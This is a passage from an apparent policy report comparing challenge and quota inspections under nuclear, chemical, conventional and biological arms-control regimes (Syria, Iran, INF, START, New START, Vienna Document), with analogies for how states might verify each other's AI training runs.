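Paragraph 73 seems written for such a situation, because the state's explanations were inadequate, the agency had no other right of entry, and it could name the places it wanted to see. In February 2009 James Acton, Mark Fitzpatrick and Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, publicly urged it to request a special inspection. Olli Heinonen, who had just left the same post, did so in November 2010. That year the American ambassador to the agency, Glyn Davies, said that some countries were beginning to ask whether it was time for one. Officials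 at the agency wanted to lower the threshold for special inspections, which would have made a request less exceptional.

The agency never made the request, perhaps partly because the reactor was gone, which made it hard to call access urgent, and because a refusal would have sent the matter to the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria. Instead, Director General Yukiya Amano reported in May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

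So the agency reached a formal finding without the special inspection that was supposed to come first. It relied on satellite photographs, intelligence from member states, the traces of uranium and Syria's failure to explain them. A special inspection might have added little at the bombed site but more at the other three. In 2024, 16 years after the agency first asked, the same Syrian government agreed to sampling at those three sites, and the agency found uranium particles at one of them. In August 2026 Syria's new government reportedly agreed to hand over nuclear material left from the old programme, according to FDD's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a collection of the institute's commentary.

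### Complementary access, a less accusing alternative

The agency now has an easier way to reach undeclared places. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, requires a state to declare much more, including mines, research without nuclear material and the buildings around its nuclear facilities. It also gives inspectors access to these places, known as complementary access. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. The agency may also name a location the state has not declared and ask to take environmental samples there. If the state cannot admit the inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, and it may use managed access to protect secrets.

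The protocol avoids treating these visits as a judgement on the state. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from an American national laboratory, includes the rule that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically" check what a state has declared. At nuclear sites, the agency may choose locations selectively to confirm that nothing undeclared is there, without first concluding that the state's explanations are inadequate. If it has a question about a state's information, it normally gives the state a chance to answer, but it need not wait if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

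Inspectors used complementary access 140 times between July 2021 and June 2022, or nearly three times a week, while special inspections have averaged about one every 25 years. The comparison makes complementary access look somewhat better than it is, because many of those visits were to places that raised no concern. Visiting such places is still useful, because a visit prompted by suspicion then looks much like the others. A state that receives inspectors often, along with more than 140 other states that have the protocol in force, also has little reason to treat any one visit as an insult.

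The agency has this ordinary access only in states that have accepted the protocol. North Korea never did, and Syria did not have it in force when the agency was asking about Dair Alzour. In the states that cause the most concern, the agency may therefore have only the special inspection, which it is most reluctant to use.

### Iran's undeclared sites

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Director General Rafael Grossi sent to the Board in June, Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and stopped its latest period of provisional application in February 2021. The agency has had no complementary access in the country since.

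While the protocol applied, the agency got into several suspect places, often too late to see much. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe what happened at four of them:

- At Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the weapons programme in Tehran, Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. Inspectors arrived in June 2004 and found nothing they could sample. Iran did not let them examine the rubble it had carted away.
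- At Varamin, a pilot plant for converting uranium, Iran removed the equipment in 2004. Inspectors found uranium particles there 16 years later.
- Turquz-Abad was an open-air store in Tehran. Iran emptied it in 2018 and 2019, but inspectors still found particles in 2019.
- At Marivan, where Iran had tested high explosives, the agency asked for access in 2019. Iran razed part of the site and let inspectors in only in August 2020. They could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

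Uranium traces survived determined cleaning, so late access was still useful. But the traces showed only that material had once been in a place, and the agency wanted to know where it had gone. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquz-Abad despite years of consultation (UN News, 2025). That comes close to the condition in paragraph 73, that a state's explanations are inadequate. Albright and colleagues also describe evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including the questions inspectors planned to ask. The open-ended consultation involved in a special inspection would have given Iran still more time to prepare.

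In November 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to meet its obligations, according to Crisis Group, a research organisation that follows conflicts. The phrase comes from paragraph 18, which the Board had used against North Korea to support Blix's request for a special inspection. With Iran, the Board used the paragraph without any such request. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

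### Iran's closed sites since June 2025

The attacks widened the problem from a few old sites to nearly the whole programme. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Before the war the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. It no longer knows where the uranium is. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, calculates in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long.

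In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution pressing Iran for information about its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and asked to check the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had been attacked. At the end of the month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

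A memorandum between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not reopen the sites. Grossi argued that it required inspections (Reuters, 2026), but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit anyone. The Board had voted on 10 June, by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, that Iran must supply complete information and give the agency "all access it requires". Its resolution again used the words "essential and urgent".

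Iran still did not comply, and in September the Board reported it to the Security Council. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the step "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China could block any action there (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). In mid-November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Days later Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed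 nuclear sites*).

No government or agency official appears to have publicly proposed a special inspection of Iran in 2025 or 2026. Grossi's June report and the Board's resolution of that month do not mention one. The four Western powers' joint statement introducing the September resolution, published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), does not mention one either, although it reviews the Board's options since June 2025 in some detail. Outside experts also called for other measures instead. Albright and colleagues recommended referral to the Security Council and the return of UN sanctions, and FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026) called for full access and a return to the Additional Protocol.

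There is a good legal reason for the omission in the case of the bombed enrichment plants. Iran declared them, so it already owes the agency ordinary access. Requesting a special inspection of Natanz could suggest that the agency needed Iran's agreement to access it already had a right to. A special inspection to verify a special report would avoid that problem, since it involves no accusation. Iran must file such a report when an unusual event may have led to the loss of nuclear material. The agency reminded Iran of this duty in November 2025, but Iran has not filed the report.

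The legal reason is weaker at other places. Satellite pictures show activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site whose interior is unknown to inspectors, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The agency could name that site in a request. But the right to inspect a particular place is of limited use for finding the enrichment plant Iran has declared at Isfahan, whose precise location the agency does not know, or the missing cylinders, which could be almost anywhere.

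### Why the agency so rarely asks

Deterrence explains little of this record. North Korea had separated its undeclared plutonium before its agreement took effect, so the threat of a special inspection came too late to deter it. Syria is a better test because, by the American account, it began building its reactor around 2001, eight years after the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea. Syria may have concluded from that episode that it could refuse one. As with the chemical treaty, the record cannot show whether other governments gave up secret projects for fear of inspection. If any did, complementary access would deserve much of the credit.

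The agency's procedure shifts the burden of accusing away from the state that supplies a tip, which need not sign the request. Russia or Iran may guess where the information came from, but no rival has to ask the agency for a vote, defend its evidence in public or risk a retaliatory inspection. If fear of these consequences were the main reason states don't use challenge inspections, special inspections should be much more common, but they are only slightly more common.

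Seeking an inspection still carries risks, however, and some of them shift to the agency. Israel and the United States kept what they knew about the Syrian reactor from the agency until it was too late for an inspection. The agency also needs the suspected state's cooperation for all its other work there. Iran responded to a critical resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Rauf, and responded to another a year later by cancelling the Cairo agreement. North Korea responded to the agency's demands by threatening to leave the treaty. A Director General who asks to inspect one more building may therefore lose the cameras and inspectors already in place. A government that disputes a rival's training run has no such access to lose, unless the same agreement also provides for routine checks in the rival's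 data centres.

In most ordinary cases, the agency has used less burdensome substitutes for special inspections. Where the Additional Protocol applies, it can usually visit a suspect site without invoking a special inspection. Elsewhere, it has relied on letters, negotiated visits, satellite images and intelligence. These methods were enough for the Board to find Syria and Iran in non-compliance, but not to locate Iran's uranium.

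An inspection might well have settled the question in North Korea, where the waste held a physical record of the plutonium, but at Dair Alzour and Lavisan-Shian the evidence was mostly gone. The difference was due to delay, and paragraph 77 allows long delays. Delay would matter less in a training dispute, because a published commitment fixes the record. But if a state withheld its checkpoints, the dispute would become one about access, like Iran's.

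When a state refused an inspection, protection by its allies had more effect on what followed than on whether the Board would criticise the refusal. The Board decides such questions by a simple majority of votes for or against, so abstentions do not count. The chemical treaty's two-thirds rule, applied to the Board's 35 seats, would require 24 votes.

| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
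|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993: report North Korea to the Security Council | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| June 2011: find Syria in non-compliance and report it | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| June 2025: find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026: require Iran to give access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Only the vote on North Korea would have passed under the chemical treaty's rule. The nuclear system therefore makes it easier to condemn a state, and the Board has done so repeatedly. The Security Council did not then make any of these states open the disputed sites. A Director General who expects the same result again gains little from a formal refusal beyond a clear record of it. In Iran's case, the Board already has that record without a special inspection.

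## Strategic arms treaties and inspections by quota

Between 1988 and 2020 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, carried out more than 2,000 inspections of each other's nuclear forces. Three treaties gave each side an annual quota of short-notice inspections. The inspecting side chose the places and dates and did not have to accuse the other side or give a reason.

The two rivals inspected each other using their own officers, without an international agency. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found that two-party agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If the United States and China agreed to check each other's training runs, they would probably start with the same arrangement.

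### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In March 1987 the United States had proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting. Washington then faced the same difficulty as in the chemical weapons talks that year.

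Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, said in an oral history interview for ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that his colleagues kept finding loopholes in their own proposals and tightening the inspections to close them. But for every right they demanded in Soviet factories, the Soviets would get the same right in American ones. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, because the American proposal would have let the Soviets demand entry to a Kellogg's factory to check that it wasn't making missiles.

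In late August 1987 American negotiators eased their inspection demands. Time magazine called the turnaround extraordinary for Reagan, who had attacked an earlier arms treaty for its weak verification. The retreat was easier because the two sides had by then agreed to give up these missiles worldwide, so inspectors would not have to establish how many were left. Any missile found after the deadline would be a violation.

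Glitman believed the Soviets were making offers they would not have carried out, to look more open than the Americans. The National Security Archive concludes from its documents that Moscow was willing to go further than Washington, and notes that Gorbachev offered a deeper inspection system in April 1987. Neither government found out which view was right, because the United States narrowed its own proposal first. The final treaty limited inspections to sites the two sides had declared, including sites they had since closed.

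### Quotas and how the two sides used them

INF inspectors first checked every declared site within 90 days, 133 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American. They then watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles and visited sites as they closed. For 13 years, up to 30 inspectors at a time also lived beside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the gates. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20, so American inspectors could open a few SS-25 canisters each year and look inside.

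The INF Treaty's quota covered short-notice inspections of declared sites and of sites that had closed. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year after that. By June 1994 each side had made 105, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). That was the full allowance for the first six years (three years of 20 and three of 15).

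When INF inspections ended in May 2001, the American envoy Steven Steiner said that the United States had conducted 540 and the other side 311, not counting factory monitoring (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), published five days earlier, gives 851 and 540 instead. It probably lists the combined total as the American one by mistake, since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures. Steiner's totals suggest that the United States used nearly all of the 80 quota inspections available to each side after mid-1994, while Russia and the other successor states used about half of theirs. Inspections were expensive, and Russia was short of money in the 1990s.

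START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. It provided for 12 kinds of inspection besides continuous monitoring at missile factories. Under three of its quotas, each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year: 15 to check declared numbers, 10 to check the warheads on a missile and three at closed sites. New START, in force from February 2011, cut the total to 18. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the reduction was smaller than it looks, because each of the ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service, covered what had taken two inspections under START I. The other eight, called "Type Two", covered stored or converted weapons and closed sites.

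| Treaty | Years of inspections | Short-notice inspections allowed to each side per year | Inspections carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2001 | 20, later 15, then 10 | 540 by the United States, 311 by the other side |
| START I | 1995–2009 | 28 | More than 600 by the United States, more than 400 by the other side |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 18 | 328 by both sides together |

Under START I, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming but named the site only after the team had landed. Starting one hour after the deadline for naming the site, nothing large enough to hide a missile could leave it. The inspectors had 24 hours, with a possible extension of eight. They could look only into spaces and containers large enough to hold what they were searching for. The treaty defined "large enough" as at least 97 per cent of the item's declared dimensions, which ruled out desk drawers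 and small rooms. When they checked warheads, the host could cover the nose of the missile as long as the inspectors could see that it carried no more warheads than permitted.

Either side could also exempt an air base for a time. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the United States wanted this because it also used its bombers in conventional wars, as in the Gulf in 1991. Inspections could have interrupted preparations for such wars.

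Ten warhead inspections a year could not establish how many warheads the other side had, but they could catch violations because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose and so could not prepare it in advance. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in 20 and inspectors picked ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Over three years it would be nearly 80 per cent. A referee could check a declared training run in a similar way by recomputing steps chosen at random, without any state having to raise a dispute. This would work poorly against a developer that had falsified only a handful of steps among millions.

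### Undeclared sites under START I

START I's "suspect-site inspections" were closer to routine inspections than to challenge inspections. The treaty listed the sites in advance, three for each side according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). They were plants, including one in Sacramento, California, that could have assembled mobile missiles in secret but had no foreign inspectors stationed at the gate. Each visit counted against the quota of 15, and because the host had agreed to the list, a visit did not imply an accusation.

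For any other place, a party had to go through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties discussed the working of the treaty. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party with an urgent concern could ask for a special session and propose a "visit with special right of access" to the place in question. The other party had seven days to answer. It had to accept the proposed date and location for the session or suggest others, but it could refuse the visit, with or without offering another way to resolve the concern. A session could last no more than 30 days, and if the parties did not agree, the procedure gave the requesting party no right of entry.

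There appears to be no public record of either side making such a visit. The lack of a record is weaker evidence here than for the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the commission's work was confidential and no rule required a report to outsiders. A few visits could have taken place without becoming public. Even so, START I gave each side only a right to request a visit, unlike Article IX of the Convention.

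The two governments could accept this because they also had satellites, which photographed the other side's territory every day, including undeclared places. The treaties forbade either side to interfere with them. Inspections mainly confirmed what satellites and exchanges of data had already shown. They also made it harder to mix illegal missiles with legal ones, so a government that cheated would have had to keep a separate hidden force, which would have cost more and been easier for satellites to detect. Satellites are much less useful for AI, because they can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

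New START dropped the list of suspect sites. Its consultative commission could discuss concerns about undeclared sites, but inspectors could again visit only declared facilities.

### The private commissions

Each of the three treaties set up a commission in which officials met behind closed doors, with no judge and no vote that could bind a party. The INF commission met 26 times in Geneva between 1988 and 2001, and the parties amended their working rules 16 times. Much of the business involved technical questions, such as what equipment inspectors could carry or what size of container they could open.

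The START I commission handled a more serious disagreement over Nenoksa, a test range for submarine missiles in northern Russia. Russia issued a new map of the range dated 5 December 1994, the day the treaty took effect. The map left out part of the land, which Russia declared to be a space launch facility. Inspectors could search almost all of a test range, so the new boundary reduced the area open to them. This mattered because rockets that launch satellites can have a lot in common with long-range missiles.

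The United States accepted the new map in March 2000, more than five years later. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000), the United States understood that Russia would let U.S. inspectors visit the removed land once, during their next ordinary inspection of the range. The annex records only this understanding, and it is not clear whether the inspectors did so.

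The arrangement let both sides avoid an accusation. The United States gained entry to a place that the treaty no longer opened to it, and Russia presented the visit as only a slightly longer routine one. The United States also stated its understanding that, in future, a state that changed the use of part of a site would have to redraw the boundary and declare the separated part. But five years was a long time to leave part of a missile range uninspected, and the method depended on Russia wanting to settle.

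Inspection by quota failed in the dispute that ended the INF Treaty because the treaty's inspection rights had lapsed in 2001, though the treaty itself was still in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. By July 2018, experts were proposing a one-time exchange of inspections, in which Americans would examine the missile and Russians the launchers (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018). The governments never agreed on one. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister near Moscow, but American officials stayed away. The United States left the treaty that August.

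In this case, a government did accuse its rival by name, and kept doing so for five years. No inspection followed because the treaty no longer provided for one. An inspection might not have settled the matter anyway, because the two sides disagreed about how far the missile could fly, and an inspector cannot determine that by looking at a missile in a tube.

### How New START's inspections ended

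The two sides used New START's quotas heavily at first. Each made all 18 permitted inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By October 2012, with about four months of the second treaty year left, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12.

In March 2020 the two governments stopped inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. American officials said in June 2022 that they were ready to resume them. That August Russia announced that it would not admit inspectors for the time being, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The treaty's commission was due to discuss the problem in Egypt in November, but the meeting did not take place, and the United States blamed Russia for calling it off (CNN (2023)).

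On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia had denied the United States its right to inspect under New START (The Washington Times, 2023). Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. Unlike most of the accusations that governments have avoided making under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American finding exposed no intelligence source, because everybody could see that Russia was not letting inspectors in. The inspection quota allowed the United States to show a violation by pointing to the denied access, without having to prove anything about hidden warheads, but it provided no way to make Russia comply.

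New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The United States instead says it wants talks that include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the United States and Russia agreed to keep talking about a successor. Nothing appears to have replaced the treaty's limits or inspections.

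Estimates of what Russia did while nobody was inspecting vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control with Russia, argues that Russia could have used the gap in inspections to load many more warheads onto its missiles, and may have thousands more than most Western estimates suggest. The larger claim rests mainly on what Russia could have done. Inspecting randomly chosen missiles would have been the obvious way to test it.

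### On-demand inspections in Europe

European states went further than the two nuclear powers in one respect, by giving one another the right to inspect undeclared places.

The Stockholm Document, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states adopted in September 1986, required states to announce large military exercises 42 days in advance and to admit observers to the largest. A state that doubted another's compliance with these rules could send four officers to inspect the area in question. The inspecting state had to give a reason, but a dispute about the reason could not delay the visit, and the host had no right to refuse. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a history of the American inspection agency, counts five inspections in 1987, the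 first full year. One was an American inspection of a Soviet exercise near Minsk that August.

The five inspections under the Stockholm Document were few compared with the several hundred INF inspections that began the following year, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has produced no challenge inspections in nearly three decades. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990 and was last updated in 2011, kept the limit of three inspections per country each year. Its members made dozens of inspections in a typical year. Other states often used up Russia's three early in the year, which left none for the large autumn exercises that worried them most.

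The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Most of its inspections took place at declared sites, where the host could not refuse. The treaty also allowed challenge inspections of any area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse these, but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. A state had to accept challenge inspections only up to 15 per cent, and later 23 per cent, of its quota of declared-site inspections. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), the version in British law, escorts could declare equipment or buildings sensitive and restrict photographs of them.

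CFE members carried out several thousand inspections of all kinds. There appears to be no public count of challenge inspections or refusals over the life of the treaty, so it is hard to say how freely states used the right to challenge. Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting any CFE inspections in December 2007, and it withdrew in November 2023.

Russia also refused an inspection under the Vienna Document as its forces gathered near Ukraine. In January 2022 it turned down a Latvian request to inspect an area in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic. The next month Ukraine used another procedure in the document, which obliges a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia did not answer, and it invaded on 24 February. Ukraine was willing to accuse Russia formally, but Ukraine was already under obvious threat and had little to lose by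 provoking it.

The European record suggests that states used these rights only partly because they did not have to give a reason. The Stockholm rules required one, and states still made inspections. It probably mattered more that nobody could reject the reason or punish the state for giving a poor one, whereas the Executive Council can do both under the chemical treaty.

Quotas seem to have helped in several ways. A limit of three protected the host from harassment, so it had less reason to resent each visit. Unused inspections expired at the end of the year, which encouraged military staffs to use them. Frequent visits made any single one less of an accusation, as with the IAEA's complementary access. The inspections were also useful beyond verification because officers saw the other side's forces and met its commanders. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about START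 I.

Military exercises were easy to inspect, however. Tens of thousands of soldiers in the open are hard to hide, and a host conducting a lawful exercise loses little by letting four officers watch it. The frequent use of quotas in Europe is good evidence that states will inspect when inspections are easy and routine, but weaker evidence that they would inspect a secret weapons plant or a company's data centre.

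Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a different way to avoid accusations in an AI treaty. Unusual readings from continuous monitoring of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. Unlike inspections under a random quota, these would respond to signs of a problem, but the states would first have to agree on which readings count as unusual.

### The visits to biological sites, 1991 to 1994

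In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and revealed that a civilian agency was hiding a large biological weapons programme. The treaty banning such weapons has no inspectors, so the United States and Britain pressed Moscow directly. Their experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites that December.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia turned these visits into a standing arrangement. Each side could visit any of the other's non-military biological sites at any time to resolve doubts, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow under rules that the three governments still had to write. The arrangement set no quota and gave no outside body a role. For non-military biological sites, it came close to the "anywhere, anytime" inspections that the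 United States had given up in the INF talks.

American and British teams went to Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian experts then visited two Pfizer drug plants in Indiana and Connecticut, a US government laboratory for animal diseases, and the British vaccine maker Evans Medical in February and March 1994. Pfizer's Indiana plant stood on the site of a factory the US government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The Russians treated this history as a cause for suspicion, although Pfizer had made antibiotics there for decades.

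The companies had little to gain from these visits. They had to open their production lines to foreign specialists and deal with suggestions that they were hiding weapons work. American drug manufacturers later cited the experience when they opposed intrusive inspections under a proposed addition to the biological weapons treaty. The three governments also failed to agree on rules for military sites. No further visits took place after early 1994, and the talks faded out over the next few years.

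Linhard had described this problem seven years earlier in his joke about the cereal factory. A government that demands access to its rival's sites has to open its own companies to inspection in return, and those companies bear much of the burden. A right to dispute training runs would create the same problem. If the United States could require a Chinese developer to produce its checkpoints and training data, China could require the same of an American developer, which would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets.

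The United States and Britain lost more than Russia did when the visits ended. Their teams had seen part of Russia's civilian programme, but they never entered the military laboratories that worried them most.

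## Comparing treaties, and what a record of no challenges can prove

Case histories like those of Syria and North Korea don't show how common challenge rights are or which treaties contain them. In 2026 several teams of researchers tried to answer such questions using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Their counts help compare what treaties allow, but don't show whether anyone used the rights.

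### How the Uppsala database describes treaties

The university's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, released the database in June 2024 and extended it a year later. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes four linked datasets, covering agreements since 1817, the weapons and facilities they regulate, their mechanisms for verifying compliance, and the links between agreements. For each verification mechanism, coders recorded features such as who inspects, how much inspectors may see, and whether it is meant to check a first declaration, an update, a challenged matter or completed disarmament. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days working with the data and drawing lessons for AI.

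*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements by their oversight and finds that nearly 40 per cent had none. The paper's heading presents the figure as a share of all regulated weapons, but it is a share of agreements, so a minor agreement counts as much as the NPT.

The most relevant count for challenge inspections is in *Who Watches?*, where Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count the same 99 mechanisms across 33 treaties.) The parties themselves run 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent) in bilateral agreements but only about half in multilateral ones, where international institutions run the rest.

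Institutions run 21 of the 99 mechanisms, and 9 of those 21 (43 per cent) deal with challenges, compared with 4 of the 78 run by the parties (5 per cent). Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states are in conflict. That is plausible, because an accused state can dismiss a rival's inspectors as biased more easily than it can dismiss the OPCW's. But bilateral treaties may have less need for challenges, because their quotas already let each side visit a declared site it distrusts.

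The effective sample is also smaller than 99, because one treaty can contribute several mechanisms, all by the same negotiators, and these are not independent cases. If coders reclassified just two of the nine institutional challenge mechanisms as run by the parties, the institutions' share would fall from 69 to 54 per cent.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, combines six features of a treaty into a verification intensity score from 0 to 100. It gives a weight of 2 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on satellites and other national monitoring have lower weights. The team chose these weights itself and built a tool that lets users change them.

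| Treaty | Verification intensity score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The ranking looks reasonable at the top but not at the bottom. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers from its leading members complete freedom of access to every station at any time, and states have used this right for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention scores higher, even though it has no inspectors. A score that rises with the number of mechanisms probably undervalues a treaty with one very strong right. Miars and colleagues attribute such outliers to the politics of each negotiation.

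The scores also leave out what happened after signing. The INF Treaty's 53.74 reflects inspection rights that lapsed 18 years before the treaty ended. New START has the same score for 2011, when both sides used their full quotas, as for 2022, when neither made an inspection. The database entry for Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be the same if members had used it a hundred times.

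The data do include one kind of state behaviour: whether states that sign a treaty go on to ratify it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant link between ratification and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether a treaty was bilateral. With so few treaties, they could easily have missed a modest effect. But if a treaty's design is a poor predictor of ratification, it is unlikely to be a good predictor of whether states would accuse one another of violating it.

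### The vote required for a test-ban inspection

A database of agreements also leaves out those that negotiators failed to reach, sometimes because they disagreed about inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful sites. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could tolerate and how much spying it would risk by admitting inspectors. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

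The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the yearly quota with a vote. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) lets any member request an inspection and gives an Executive Council of 51 states 96 hours to decide. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, so abstentions help the accuser under that treaty but hurt it under the test ban. If the United States sat on the Council and accused Russia, it could not vote on its own request. North America and Western Europe hold only ten seats, so even with the support of every ally in that group, the United States would need 21 votes from other regions.

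In return, an approved inspection would be much more thorough than a chemical one. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension, compared with 84 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The longer stay matters because radioactive gas from an underground explosion can take weeks to reach the surface.

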